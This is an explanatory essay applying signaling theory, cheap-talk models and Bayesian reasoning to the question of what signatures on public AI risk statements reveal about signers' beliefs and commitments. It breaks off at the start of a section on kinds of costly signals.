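# What signing an AI risk statement communicates: cheap talk and costly commitment

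## What are AI risk statements, and what could a signature on one tell us?

AI risk statements are short public texts in which researchers, company executives and other well-known people warn that advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm. An organizer, usually a nonprofit, circulates the text, invites people to sign it and publishes their names. Some statements only express a concern, while others make a demand, such as that companies pause the training of new systems or that nobody build a certain kind of system. Readers cannot directly observe what a signer thinks, and people who follow AI policy disagree about how much to conclude from a signature. Four statements published between March 2023 and July 2026 show the range of wordings.

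### Four statements

The earliest is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March. The signers called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and if the labs could not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They gave reasons including propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", and they also called for new regulators, watermarking, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

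Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single sentence. According to its *Statement on AI Risk*, reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. That is nearly the whole text, and it contains no request to anyone in particular. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept it short on purpose. He said in The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, quotes him as saying that with a longer text "people might object to small details". In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks went further and called for an international effort on the scale of the one against nuclear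 war, but the signers put their names only to the sentence.

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The text does not specify who would impose the prohibition or how anyone would measure the consensus. Bloomberg called the proposal a ban in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). But the institute's press material, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, denying that this was a ban "in the usual sense" and describing it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The same material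 describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's preamble has "essentially all". Years of development could separate those two thresholds, and a signer might have had either in mind.

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, released the most recent of the four statements, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Decoder reported that the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organize it. The signers worry that AI systems may soon automate AI research itself, so that capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control. They ask the U.S. government to "support an international effort" to build the technical and political means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask any company to slow down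 now. Nolan (2026) stressed this point in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* and called the statement's language careful and slightly vague.

A minimal statement expresses a concern or a priority without naming an act that anyone must take. The extinction statement is a pure example. A specific demand names an act, and preferably also who must take it and when. The pause letter comes closest to that, because it calls on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for six months. But the letter gives no measure of what counts as more powerful. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested one only afterwards, a threshold on the computation used in a training run. The other two texts are mixed cases. The superintelligence statement names a drastic act but not who must take it.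 *Pacing the Frontier* calls on the U.S. government to act, but only to prepare for a decision that somebody else might make later.

### What the signer knows and the reader does not

Signaling theory is the study of when a message or act reveals something its sender knows and its receiver does not. With an AI risk statement, the sender is the person who signs, and the receiver is anyone who reads the list of names and has to interpret it, such as a legislator, a voter, or a colleague at a rival lab. The receiver wants to know the signer's private belief about the danger and about what people should do, but has to infer it from the text and the name under it.

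A signature conveys little, because signers mostly do not choose the words. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with a few experts, and the other signers first heard of it when someone invited them to sign. Each could either sign or stay silent. The website of *Pacing the Frontier* has room for personal comments, which convey more, but it displayed 76 comments beside 1,171 names. A listed person may also not have signed at all. When the pause letter leaked before its planned release, pranksters or people with worse motives added some names without those people's knowledge, and the institute had to tighten its checks. The Center for AI Safety confirmed the signers of its statement by email or personal contact.

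Even if the name is genuine, "what the signer believes" can mean at least four separate things, and people who comment on these lists often switch between them.

The most basic thing a signature could tell us is that the signer thinks the risk is real. Signing the extinction statement is fairly direct evidence of this, since it would be odd to call something a global priority while thinking it impossible. Signing the pause letter is less direct evidence, though it is the stronger text. Someone worried only about propaganda or jobs could sign it in good conscience, and in its FAQ the institute told readers who regarded human-level AI as hype that this was OK.

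We also can't infer from a signature how large the signer thinks the risk is, because none of the four texts gives a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both honestly sign the Center for AI Safety's sentence, because a 1% chance that everyone dies is arguably enough to rank with pandemics. The phrase "a real risk" in *Pacing the Frontier* is no more exact. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, complained about this in a critique that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The employees' statement opens with the thought that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", which Soares found a mild way to describe a field where some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2% to 20% and others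 above 90%.

A signature might also reveal which policy the signer supports, though a signature on the extinction statement reveals almost nothing about that. A signature on the pause letter reveals something, but the letter makes so many proposals that a reader cannot tell which of them persuaded the signer. People who want quite different things can sign *Pacing the Frontier*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause", while one OpenAI signer commented on the statement's site that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

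The hardest thing to learn from a list of signatories is what each would give up. A six-month halt would have meant real losses for a company in the middle of a training run and none for a retired professor, yet both would have signed the same words. Continued work on AI doesn't prove that a signer was insincere, either. *Pacing the Frontier* describes companies and countries under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A person in that position could believe the danger is grave, favor a binding agreement, be ready to accept large losses under it, and still refuse to stop while rivals carry on. The signature does not distinguish that person from one who would never accept any loss.

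### How much one name should move an observer

To judge whether a signature is evidence that the signer is worried, an observer needs to compare how often worried people sign the statement with how often people who are not worried sign it.

Suppose 60% of worried people would sign a hypothetical statement if asked, and 30% of unworried people would too, perhaps out of politeness or because their friends did. A worried person is then twice as likely to sign as an unworried one, and this ratio of 2 is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose also that an observer, before seeing the list, thought each researcher had a 50% chance of being worried. Out of 200 such researchers, 100 would be worried and 60 of those would sign, while 30 of the 100 unworried researchers would sign. Since 60 of the 90 signatures would come from worried people, seeing a researcher's name should raise the observer's estimate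 from 50% to 67%.

The calculation is easier to reuse in odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* includes the odds form of Bayes' theorem among its principal rules of inference, and *Bayes' rule*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, has it in one line, which for this case comes to:

odds after seeing the signature = odds before × likelihood ratio

2 to 1 = 1 to 1 × (60% ÷ 30%)

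If 90% of worried people and 90% of unworried people would sign, the ratio in the formula is 1 and the observer learns nothing from a signature, however impressive the list looks. The result also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. With the signing rates from the earlier example, an observer who thought that only 10% of researchers were worried should put the chance that a particular signer is worried at about 18%, so the signature doesn't settle the matter. A missing name is also evidence if the person had the chance to sign. At the same rates, 40% of worried people and 70% of unworried people decline, so an observer who started at even odds should lower the chance that someone is worried to about 36% after a refusal.

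One signature can also have a different ratio for each of the four things above. Signing the extinction statement might be decent evidence that someone takes the risk seriously but almost no evidence that they want a pause. In every case, the observer learns directly only about the signer's mind. How much that shows about whether AI really is that dangerous depends on how well placed the signer is to know.

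### What people disagree about

One camp holds that a vague signature costs next to nothing and so reveals next to nothing. Meyer, writing in *Fortune* on the day the extinction statement appeared, took this line about the company leaders on the list. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had faulted the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and then signed a sentence with no pause in it. Meyer supposed that the lack of detail was a large part of the attraction: the sentence made the technology sound powerful and left the companies' options open. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had a related complaint about the superintelligence statement. As Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball argued that any concrete version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign", so that people were endorsing an aim whose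 means they might reject. (Nine months later, as an OpenAI employee, Ball signed *Pacing the Frontier*.)

The other camp grants that a more specific text would reveal more, but answers that fewer people would sign it. Soares wanted the employees to write that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with Soares on the substance but still backed the softer wording, because the word "stop" "would have lost a lot of signatories". He thought the drafters had said as much as they could without losing names. Some also defend vagueness on principle. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Ball that people can first establish publicly that many of them care about something, and work out plans afterwards. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the superintelligence statement to the campaign against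 child labor, whose supporters called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor laws are far easier to carry out.

The effect of stronger wording on how informative a signature is depends largely on who stops signing. In the example of the 200 researchers, the organizer might add a demand for an immediate pause. The share of worried researchers who sign might then fall from 60% to 20%, and the share of unworried researchers from 30% to 2%. The list would shrink from 90 names to 22, but the likelihood ratio would rise from 2 to 10, and an observer who started at even odds should now be 91% confident that a given signer is worried. Alternatively, the unworried share might fall only to 10%, because some of them want a pause for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The list would then have 30 names and the ratio would still be 2, so the organizer would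 have lost two thirds of the signatures without making the rest more informative.

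## Can a statement that costs nothing to sign still carry information?

A signature can carry information even if an unworried person could sign as easily as a worried one. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds no one, and can't be checked directly. Signing a minimal statement comes close to this, though no real signature is perfectly free. Game theorists have studied cheap talk since the early 1980s, and they find that it can be informative if the sender and the receiver want roughly similar things.

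### An adviser who wants a little too much

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an adviser who knows the facts and a decision maker who does not. The adviser can send any message, and the decision maker then chooses an action that affects them both. In the case of AI statements, the adviser could be a researcher who knows how severe the danger is, and the action could be how strictly a government regulates. Both want stricter rules when the danger is worse, but the researcher always wants somewhat stricter rules than the government does.

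Suppose severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The decision maker wants an action equal to the severity, and the adviser wants one that is 0.1 higher. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the action taken and the action they wanted.

Exact reports don't work here. If the decision maker believed them, an adviser who saw a severity of 0.5 would report 0.6. The decision maker could subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the adviser would report 0.7, and so on.

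A rough report does work. Suppose the adviser says either "low", meaning that severity is below 0.3, or "high", meaning that it is above 0.3. The decision maker's best response is the middle of the reported range, so "low" leads to an action of 0.15 and "high" to 0.65. An adviser who sees a severity of exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, and so doesn't care which word to use. At a severity of 0.2 the adviser wants 0.3, which is much closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. This adviser would still like to exaggerate by 0.1, but the only way to exaggerate is to say "high", which raises the action far too much. Above 0.3 the adviser prefers the higher action, so the adviser never gains by lying, whatever the severity.

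The split at 0.3 follows from the size of the bias. If the split is at x and the bias is b, the two actions are x/2 and (1 + x)/2, and the point halfway between them is x/2 + 1/4. The adviser at the split has to want exactly that halfway point:

x + b = x/2 + 1/4, so x = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the "low" range ends at 0.3. The range shrinks as the bias grows and disappears at 0.25. An adviser with a bias above 0.25 would say "high" whatever the facts were, so the decision maker ignores the message and chooses 0.5.

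This adviser can credibly use at most two words in a single message. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, derives a general rule implying that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole scale is only 1 long. A longer conversation helps only slightly. The slides describe a scheme, due to Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, in which the adviser first gives a rough answer and then a lottery determines whether there will be a second question. In this example, the scheme lowers the decision maker's average squared error only from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

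Still, a message as rough as "low" or "high" removes about 63% of the average squared error, which would be 0.083 with no message at all. The adviser's own average loss falls by the same amount, so both sides want the message to be informative.

The example bears on Meyer's suspicion that company leaders liked the extinction statement because it was vague. The adviser's message is vague even though it leaves out nothing the adviser could have said credibly. Readers would likewise have had good reason to discount an exact probability from a signer with a known stake in the outcome. Hendrycks also gave a simpler explanation for the short text, that details put people off. So a reader can't conclude from missing detail that the signers were insincere. Vagueness doesn't prove they were sincere either, because an adviser with a bias of 0.4 would also say "high". To tell the two advisers apart,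 the reader needs to know something about what each of them wants.

"High" is also vaguer than "low". Because this adviser leans toward alarm, "low" covers less than a third of the scale and "high" covers the rest. Warnings from people who favor strong action are therefore likely to be less precise than their reassurances.

### When a free message is believable

The model assumes that the decision maker knows the adviser's bias. Readers of a list of signers have to guess at it, and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) helps explain how they might do so. In its running example, a company called Rayco wants to put a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job if her ability is high and in an easier one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in the easier job with high ability and stressed in the demanding one with low ability, she can tell Rayco the truth, and Rayco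 can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, her claim to high ability gives Rayco no information, since she would make it either way.

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. We can apply this test to each signer of the extinction statement. A researcher may expect public alarm to bring strict rules for their own work. If they thought the danger was small, they would not want the public to think it was large, so their signature passes the test. A charity director's signature fails if the charity raises more money when people are frightened, because the director would like the public to believe in the danger whether or not it exists. The director may be sincere, but a reader who knows only about this financial incentive can't tell.

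Arguments about signers' motives are therefore relevant, even if often unpleasant. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the programmer O'Callahan (2026) complains that some people always look for an ulterior motive behind calls for AI regulation, such as a wish to capture the regulators or to hype a product. He signed because he agreed with the statement, and he believes that every signer he knows is sincere. This is useful testimony about people most readers don't know, but it can't settle the matter for a reader who suspects him of the same motives.

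A reader could also ignore every free message. Game theorists call this outcome babbling. If the listener ignores the words, the speaker has no reason to choose them carefully, so the listener is right to ignore them. Babbling is always logically consistent, but Farrell and Rabin find it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They think listeners start with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. They add that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. In one bargaining experiment they cite, subjects who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for purely self-interested players. If signers are also more honest than the theory predicts, a model of advisers who lie whenever it benefits them will understate how much a free signature reveals.

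Signers who call for a coordinated slowdown may also seem to be telling their rivals what they themselves would do, and such messages are harder to trust than messages about facts. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who each get 9 if both hunt a stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one goes after the stag, she gets nothing, and the other, who has the rabbits to herself, gets 8. Suppose Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt the stag. If she expects Calliope to believe her, she does best by keeping her word, since 9 is better than 8. But she would want Calliope to believe her even if she meant to hunt rabbits, since she would then get 8 instead of 7. A lab that announces it would slow down if others did is in a similar position, because it gains when rivals slow down, whatever it plans to do itself. Farrell and Rabin nevertheless suspect that talking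 would help the hunters cooperate a good deal, and they note that antitrust law forbids competitors to chat about prices, which would be odd if such talk were harmless.

People can also use a free public act to show whose side they are on. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (Foster, 2020) studies acts that cost politicians nothing and change nothing, such as campaign statements or adding their names to a bill, as possible attempts to show that they share a constituent's preferences. Some signatures on AI statements may serve the same purpose, and a reader would learn more from those about the signer's allegiances than about the danger.

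### Advisers who want different things

A reader who doubts one adviser can ask another, but whether this helps depends on the advisers' biases. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan studied a decision maker who consults two fully informed but biased experts in turn. They proved that a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, and always helps if their biases are opposed.

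We can see why by adding a second adviser to the example above, one who wants an action 0.1 lower than the decision maker does. The decision maker asks the first adviser whether severity is above 0.2 and the second whether it is above 0.8. Honest answers lead to actions of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Neither adviser gains by lying, because each is indifferent between the two nearest actions at the dividing line they are asked about. At a severity of 0.2 the first wants 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, and at 0.8 the second wants 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. (If their answers contradict each other, the decision maker can choose 0.5, which gives neither a reason to lie.) The average squared error falls from 0.031 with one adviser to 0.019 with two. If both advisers wanted an action 0.1 too high, the same calculation would put the lower dividing line below zero, and the second adviser would add nothing.

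If the second adviser reports a severity above 0.8, the decision maker can rely on the report, because this adviser prefers lower actions and has no reason to exaggerate. An AI statement is therefore more informative when its signers have conflicting interests than when it has many signers who all want the same thing.

*Pacing the Frontier* shows how hard this is to judge in practice. Its signers work for competing frontier AI companies, so they presumably disagree about who should slow down first. But if a reader suspects that the whole industry likes to make its products sound powerful, every signer might share that motive, and a thousand names would do no more to remove the suspicion than ten. The suspicion that big companies want rules to keep out small ones is weaker, because such rules would hurt venture-backed labs such as Thinking Machines. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for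 new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that employees of these labs signed too.

Even a single biased adviser can be believable on some questions. Wolitzky's slides include an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer can't trust the seller's praise, but can trust the seller to say which good is better, because the seller gains nothing by misleading the buyer about that. In the example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, someone who always wants more public concern about AI may still be a fair guide to which AI danger is worst, even if they are a poor guide to how much concern is right. The comparison would stop working if the seller earned more on one of the goods, because the seller would always praise that one. A theorem in the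 slides implies that the seller could usually still send some other informative message. Wolitzky adds that it is unclear how well such results hold if the seller's preferences vary slightly in ways the buyer can't see.

### What a refusal can reveal

In the earlier example, where 60% of worried people and 30% of unworried people signed, a refusal changed an observer's estimate about as much as a signature did. When signing has almost no downside and almost everyone who agrees with the statement signs it, a refusal can be much more informative than a signature.

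Suppose an organizer asks 100 worried and 100 unworried researchers to sign a mild sentence about AI risk. 95 of the worried researchers sign, and 60 of the unworried ones do too, because the sentence is harmless and a friend asked. An observer who thought a given researcher was 50% likely to be worried should raise that only to 61% after seeing them sign. Declining is more informative, because people need a stronger reason to refuse a statement that is easy to sign. Only 5 of the 45 people who declined are worried, so the observer should lower the estimate for any one of them to 11%.

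A refusal to sign is good evidence of disagreement only if the person would normally have signed something they agreed with. Suppose half of the researchers in each group never sign public statements on any subject. The likelihood ratio for a signature stays the same, because the number of signers halves in both groups, but a refusal now lowers the estimate only from 50% to 43%. Employers' rules and dislike of the wording can have a similar effect.

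Some people also gain by keeping quiet. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco will hire her as a well-paid manager if it doesn't know, but will pay her less to do the task herself if she tells it. She therefore prefers to say nothing whichever task is the right one, so Rayco can't tell from her silence which one it is. A scientist who hopes to mediate between AI companies and their critics might refuse to sign any statement for a similar reason.

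The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign a letter about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but published its own position three days later. The company warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than American ones, and that people might misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but it added that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anyone who had read its absence from the letter as support for a ban would have inferred too much, at least by the company's own account.

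### Why a hundred signatures are not a hundred pieces of evidence

An observer can combine signatures only if they all bear on the same question, such as whether the danger from AI is serious. Suppose a researcher has a 55% chance of signing if it is serious and a 50% chance if it isn't. Each signature then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which is very weak evidence. But if each researcher decides independently, the ratios multiply, and a hundred signatures have a combined ratio of 1.1 to the 100th power, or about 13,800, which is very strong evidence.

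The multiplication fails if the signers relied on each other. If ninety-nine of them simply copied the first, the observer has one person's judgment and ninety-nine repetitions of it, and the combined ratio is still 1.1. Here is what each possibility would do to an observer who began by thinking it only 1% likely that the danger is serious:

| How the hundred signers decided | Combined likelihood ratio | Observer's new estimate |
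|---|---|---|
| Each independently | about 13,800 | 99.3% |
| In ten groups of ten, each group copying one member | about 2.6 | 2.6% |
| Ninety-nine copying the first | 1.1 | 1.1% |

Real lists lie somewhere in between, and it is hard to know where. Organizers often recruit people they know, who then ask their colleagues. O'Callahan knew some of his fellow signers, and thousands of researchers share employers, conferences and reading lists. Even if people never discuss a statement, their judgments aren't independent if the same few papers persuaded them all. A copy of the list for *Pacing the Frontier* from launch day has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, whose connections outsiders can't trace. By early August Willison gave the total as 1,324. The 190 or so who joined after the launch could see who had already signed, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Some may have followed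 the crowd. Others may have already held the same view and waited until it felt safe to express it, which would make their signatures better evidence than their late arrival suggests.

Close networks also have an advantage. *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, by Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, reports laboratory and online experiments in which people could share information within social groups before deciding whether to protest. Sharing changed their decisions and led policy makers to better choices when the two sides' interests conflicted strongly. Ten colleagues who pool what they know before signing give the observer fewer independent judgments than ten strangers, but each judgment is better informed.

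An observer also needs to know how many people declined, which a published list of names doesn't show. With the same signing rates, each refusal has a ratio of 45% to 50%, or 0.9. If the organizer asked 200 researchers and 100 signed, the signatures and refusals together have a ratio of about 0.37, which is mild evidence against serious danger. If the danger were serious, about 110 people should have signed.

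*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) treats petitions and protests as informal elections whose turnout a policy maker has to interpret. Only people whose decision to take part depends on what they know make the turnout informative. Committed activists, who would sign whatever the evidence was, add noise because the policy maker can't tell how many of them there are. If the number of activists could easily vary by several hundred, a few hundred extra signatures may not mean that anyone has learned anything.

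Even sincere and well-meaning signers can make a count of signatures uninformative if they think strategically. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, proved that if each citizen's information is too imprecise, no number of citizens can convey it through a petition, even when their conflict with the policy maker is small. Suppose a government will act only if it is 60% sure of a danger, while citizens want it to act at 50%. A citizen's signature affects the decision only if everyone else's evidence has brought the government to about 60%. A citizen with slight private doubts, enough to lower 60% to 55%, would still want action, so they would sign. If everybody reasons like this, everybody signs, and the government learns nothing from the count. A citizen with strong contrary evidence, enough to lower 60% to 40%, would not sign, so a petition can convey precise information.

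Few people who sign an AI statement probably reason this carefully about tipping points. But the simpler thought that signing can't hurt, because the government is too complacent anyway, has the same effect. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, a cost of taking part can make the count informative again when the policy maker is much harder to convince than the citizens.

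## When does a cost make a signature credible?

A cost makes a signature more informative only if it deters unworried people more than worried ones. The economist Michael Spence worked out this principle for education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In a simple version of his model, some workers produce 2 units and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to everyone else. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but the more productive workers find it easier, so a degree costs them 0.75 and the others 1.5. A degree raises anyone's wage by 1, so only the more productive workers get one, and employers are right to pay graduates more.

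If a degree cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get one, and if it cost everyone 1.5, nobody would. Employers would learn nothing about a worker in either case.

Signing an AI statement may cost everyone the same, but worried people usually have more to gain because they care more about what the statement might achieve. The cost is therefore smaller for them relative to the benefit.

### Who signs at a given price

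Suppose people value signing at one unit for each percentage point of risk they assign to catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 20% values signing at 20 units, and signs if the cost is lower than that. Suppose also that people's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 50%, so an observer who knows nothing else about a person should guess that their estimate is 25%.

If signing costs 5 units, the 90% of people whose estimate is above 5% sign. Their average estimate is 27.5%, so a signature hardly changes the observer's guess. If signing costs 30 units, only 40% of people sign, and their average estimate is 40%. A refusal becomes less informative as the cost rises. The people who refuse have an average estimate of 2.5% when the cost is 5 units, but 15% when it is 30, because many fairly worried people also refuse at the higher cost.

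The cost is informative here because worried people value signing more. Suppose instead that everyone valued signing at 20 units, perhaps to please the friend who asked, and that costs were spread evenly from 0 to 40 and unrelated to anyone's beliefs. Half of the people would sign, and their average estimate of the risk would be 25%, the same as everyone else's. An observer would therefore learn nothing from a signature about how much risk the signer sees, even though some signers made real sacrifices.

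Rewards for signing can also cancel out a cost. Suppose signers receive 10 units' worth of praise, whatever they believe. If signing costs 5, the praise exceeds the cost, so everyone signs, including people who see no risk, and an observer learns nothing about their beliefs from a signature. If signing costs 30, the praise reduces the net cost to 20. Then 60% sign, and their average risk estimate is 35%, instead of 40% without the praise. An observer who counts the cost but not the praise will overestimate how worried the signers are.

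The cost of signing also differs between jobs. Suppose it is 2 units for a professor and 30 for an employee of an AI company, whose managers may object. If an organizer invites 100 of each, 96 professors and 40 employees will sign. The professors who sign have an average estimate of 26%, barely above the starting guess, while the employees who sign average 40%. The average for the whole list is about 30%, which is too high for the professors and much too low for the employees. To interpret the list, a reader therefore needs to know where each signer works.

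This example assumes that professors and employees start with the same spread of beliefs, but they may not. People who think AI is very dangerous might avoid jobs at AI companies, or take them to make the technology safer. If employees' estimates went no higher than 40%, the employees who signed would have an average estimate of 35%. Anonymity can also lower the cost of signing. An employer can't easily punish the anonymous signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, so those who trusted the organizers to protect their names may have faced a cost closer to a professor's.

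### Honest signers may not have to pay

Biologists have studied the same problem in animals. Amotz Zahavi argued that a signal is reliable because it is costly. The usual example, which You On AI's *Honest Signal* also gives, is the peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can grow and carry. Later biologists added that a signal can cost an honest animal little, as long as it would cost a dishonest one more than it could gain by deceiving others. Yoder (2026) makes the same point about governments in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. A credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but not necessarily to the honest one who actually sends it.

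A signature's credibility depends on what signing would have cost a person who didn't mean it, so evidence that signers suffered isn't essential. A researcher who has warned colleagues about AI catastrophe for years loses almost nothing by signing a statement about it, since everybody already knows their opinion. Another researcher, who has told the same colleagues for years that the danger is nonsense, would look ridiculous if they signed without having changed their mind. If the prospect of ridicule keeps such people off the list, the signatures on it are credible even though nobody who signed lost anything.

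Yoder finds that signals of this kind are common when a state wants to show that it is willing to fight, and rarer when it wants to show that its aims are friendly. Friendly acts, such as disarming, often leave a state exposed, so even a well-meaning government hesitates. An AI company that wants to prove it would put safety first has a similar problem, since it may refuse to stop alone even if it sincerely wants a general slowdown.

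Yoder also argues that rising powers have strong reasons to cooperate while they are weak, so their cooperation doesn't reliably predict what they will do once they are strong. By analogy, a lab that has fallen behind would benefit from a general slowdown whatever it thinks about the danger, so its support for one is weaker evidence of its beliefs than the same support from the leading lab.

### Promises that cost something only if broken

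Someone can also make a statement credible by making a promise that would be costly to break. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares this with bearing a cost up front. In its models, a government wants to show a rival that it will fight if challenged. It can send a sunk cost signal by spending something it can't recover whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. Tying its hands costs the government nothing if the rival never challenges it, or if it does what it said it would.

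In these models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because no one would believe a signal that bluffers were willing to copy. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely, since a leader who has made it harder to back down may have to fight. Fearon acknowledged that the logic that rules out bluffing does not seem to hold in every real crisis.

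An employee whose manager is furious on the day the list appears has paid a sunk cost. To tie their hands, a signer would have to make a promise that they could later be caught breaking. Consider the head of an AI company who promises to halt training if an outside test finds a certain dangerous ability, and suppose that the test will find it. The promise earns 10 units of praise. Halting would cost an insincere leader 50 units, and the public would impose a penalty of 80 on a leader it caught breaking the promise. So a leader who breaks it can expect to lose:

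expected penalty = chance that people recognize the breach × 80

A sincere leader would halt anyway and so loses nothing by promising. If the chance of recognition is below 12.5%, the expected penalty is smaller than the praise, and an insincere leader will also make the promise and then break it. Above 12.5%, an insincere leader does better to stay silent, so the promise is good evidence of sincerity. To hold a leader who was sincere at first but later changes their mind, the expected penalty has to exceed the 50 units they would lose by halting, which requires a chance of recognition above 62.5%. Between 12.5% and 62.5%, the promise is therefore good evidence of what a leader intends when making it, but the expected penalty is too small to make them keep it if they change their mind.

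In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) run into both problems when they ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The penalty for breaking such a promise would have to exceed anything even a very aggressive government could hope to gain, and advanced AI might make that gain enormous. Intentions can also change, because new people take office and power may change those who already hold it. Company leaders face the same temptations on a smaller scale.

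The public must also be willing to punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. The historical evidence that such penalties matter is mixed. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that fear of punishment by an audience played a crucial part in any of them.

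### Why "global priority" ties nobody's hands

Even an angry public can punish a breach only if it can recognize it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" for a closely related problem, how hard it is to send a signal successfully without taking the action that goes with it.

The signers of the extinction statement agreed that reducing the risk should be a "global priority". The statement doesn't commit them to any specific action, so a signer could later train a larger model, cut a safety budget or ignore the subject, and nobody could prove that they had broken a commitment. In the formula above, the chance that people recognize a breach is zero, so the expected penalty is also zero, however large the penalty for a proven breach would be.

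Critics can still accuse such a signer of hypocrisy, but the signer can easily answer that careful work on advanced AI is the best way to reduce the danger. The statement may restrict what signers can say more than what they can do. Someone who signed it and later told a legislature that talk of extinction was fantasy would have to explain the contradiction. This gives signers some reason to be consistent in public, but it does not commit them to doing anything.

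A statement that names an act commits a signer only if the signer is the one who has to perform it. A professor who signed the pause letter could not break it, since professors don't train the systems it covered. A lab head who signed and kept training would have looked much worse, but could have replied that the letter asked all labs to stop together. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* directed their request to the U.S. government and promised nothing about their own work. An employee could commit themselves by writing, for example, "I will resign if my company trains a model above this size before an outside audit." Anyone could later check whether the company had trained the model and whether the employee still worked there.

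Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. The software firm NineTwoThree calls this the only hard commitment that any frontier lab had put in writing at the time. When Anthropic later rewrote the pledge, people could see what it had dropped. A critic quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* said that all the labs give in to their incentives, but that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. A vaguer pledge would probably have spared the company this damage to its reputation, but the prospect of the damage did not stop it from making the change. The company had also kept the power to revise its own policy, so it could withdraw the promise openly instead of breaking it.

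### Four ways to pay

Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Quek noticed that these two distinctions allow four combinations and named the two that Fearon had left out.

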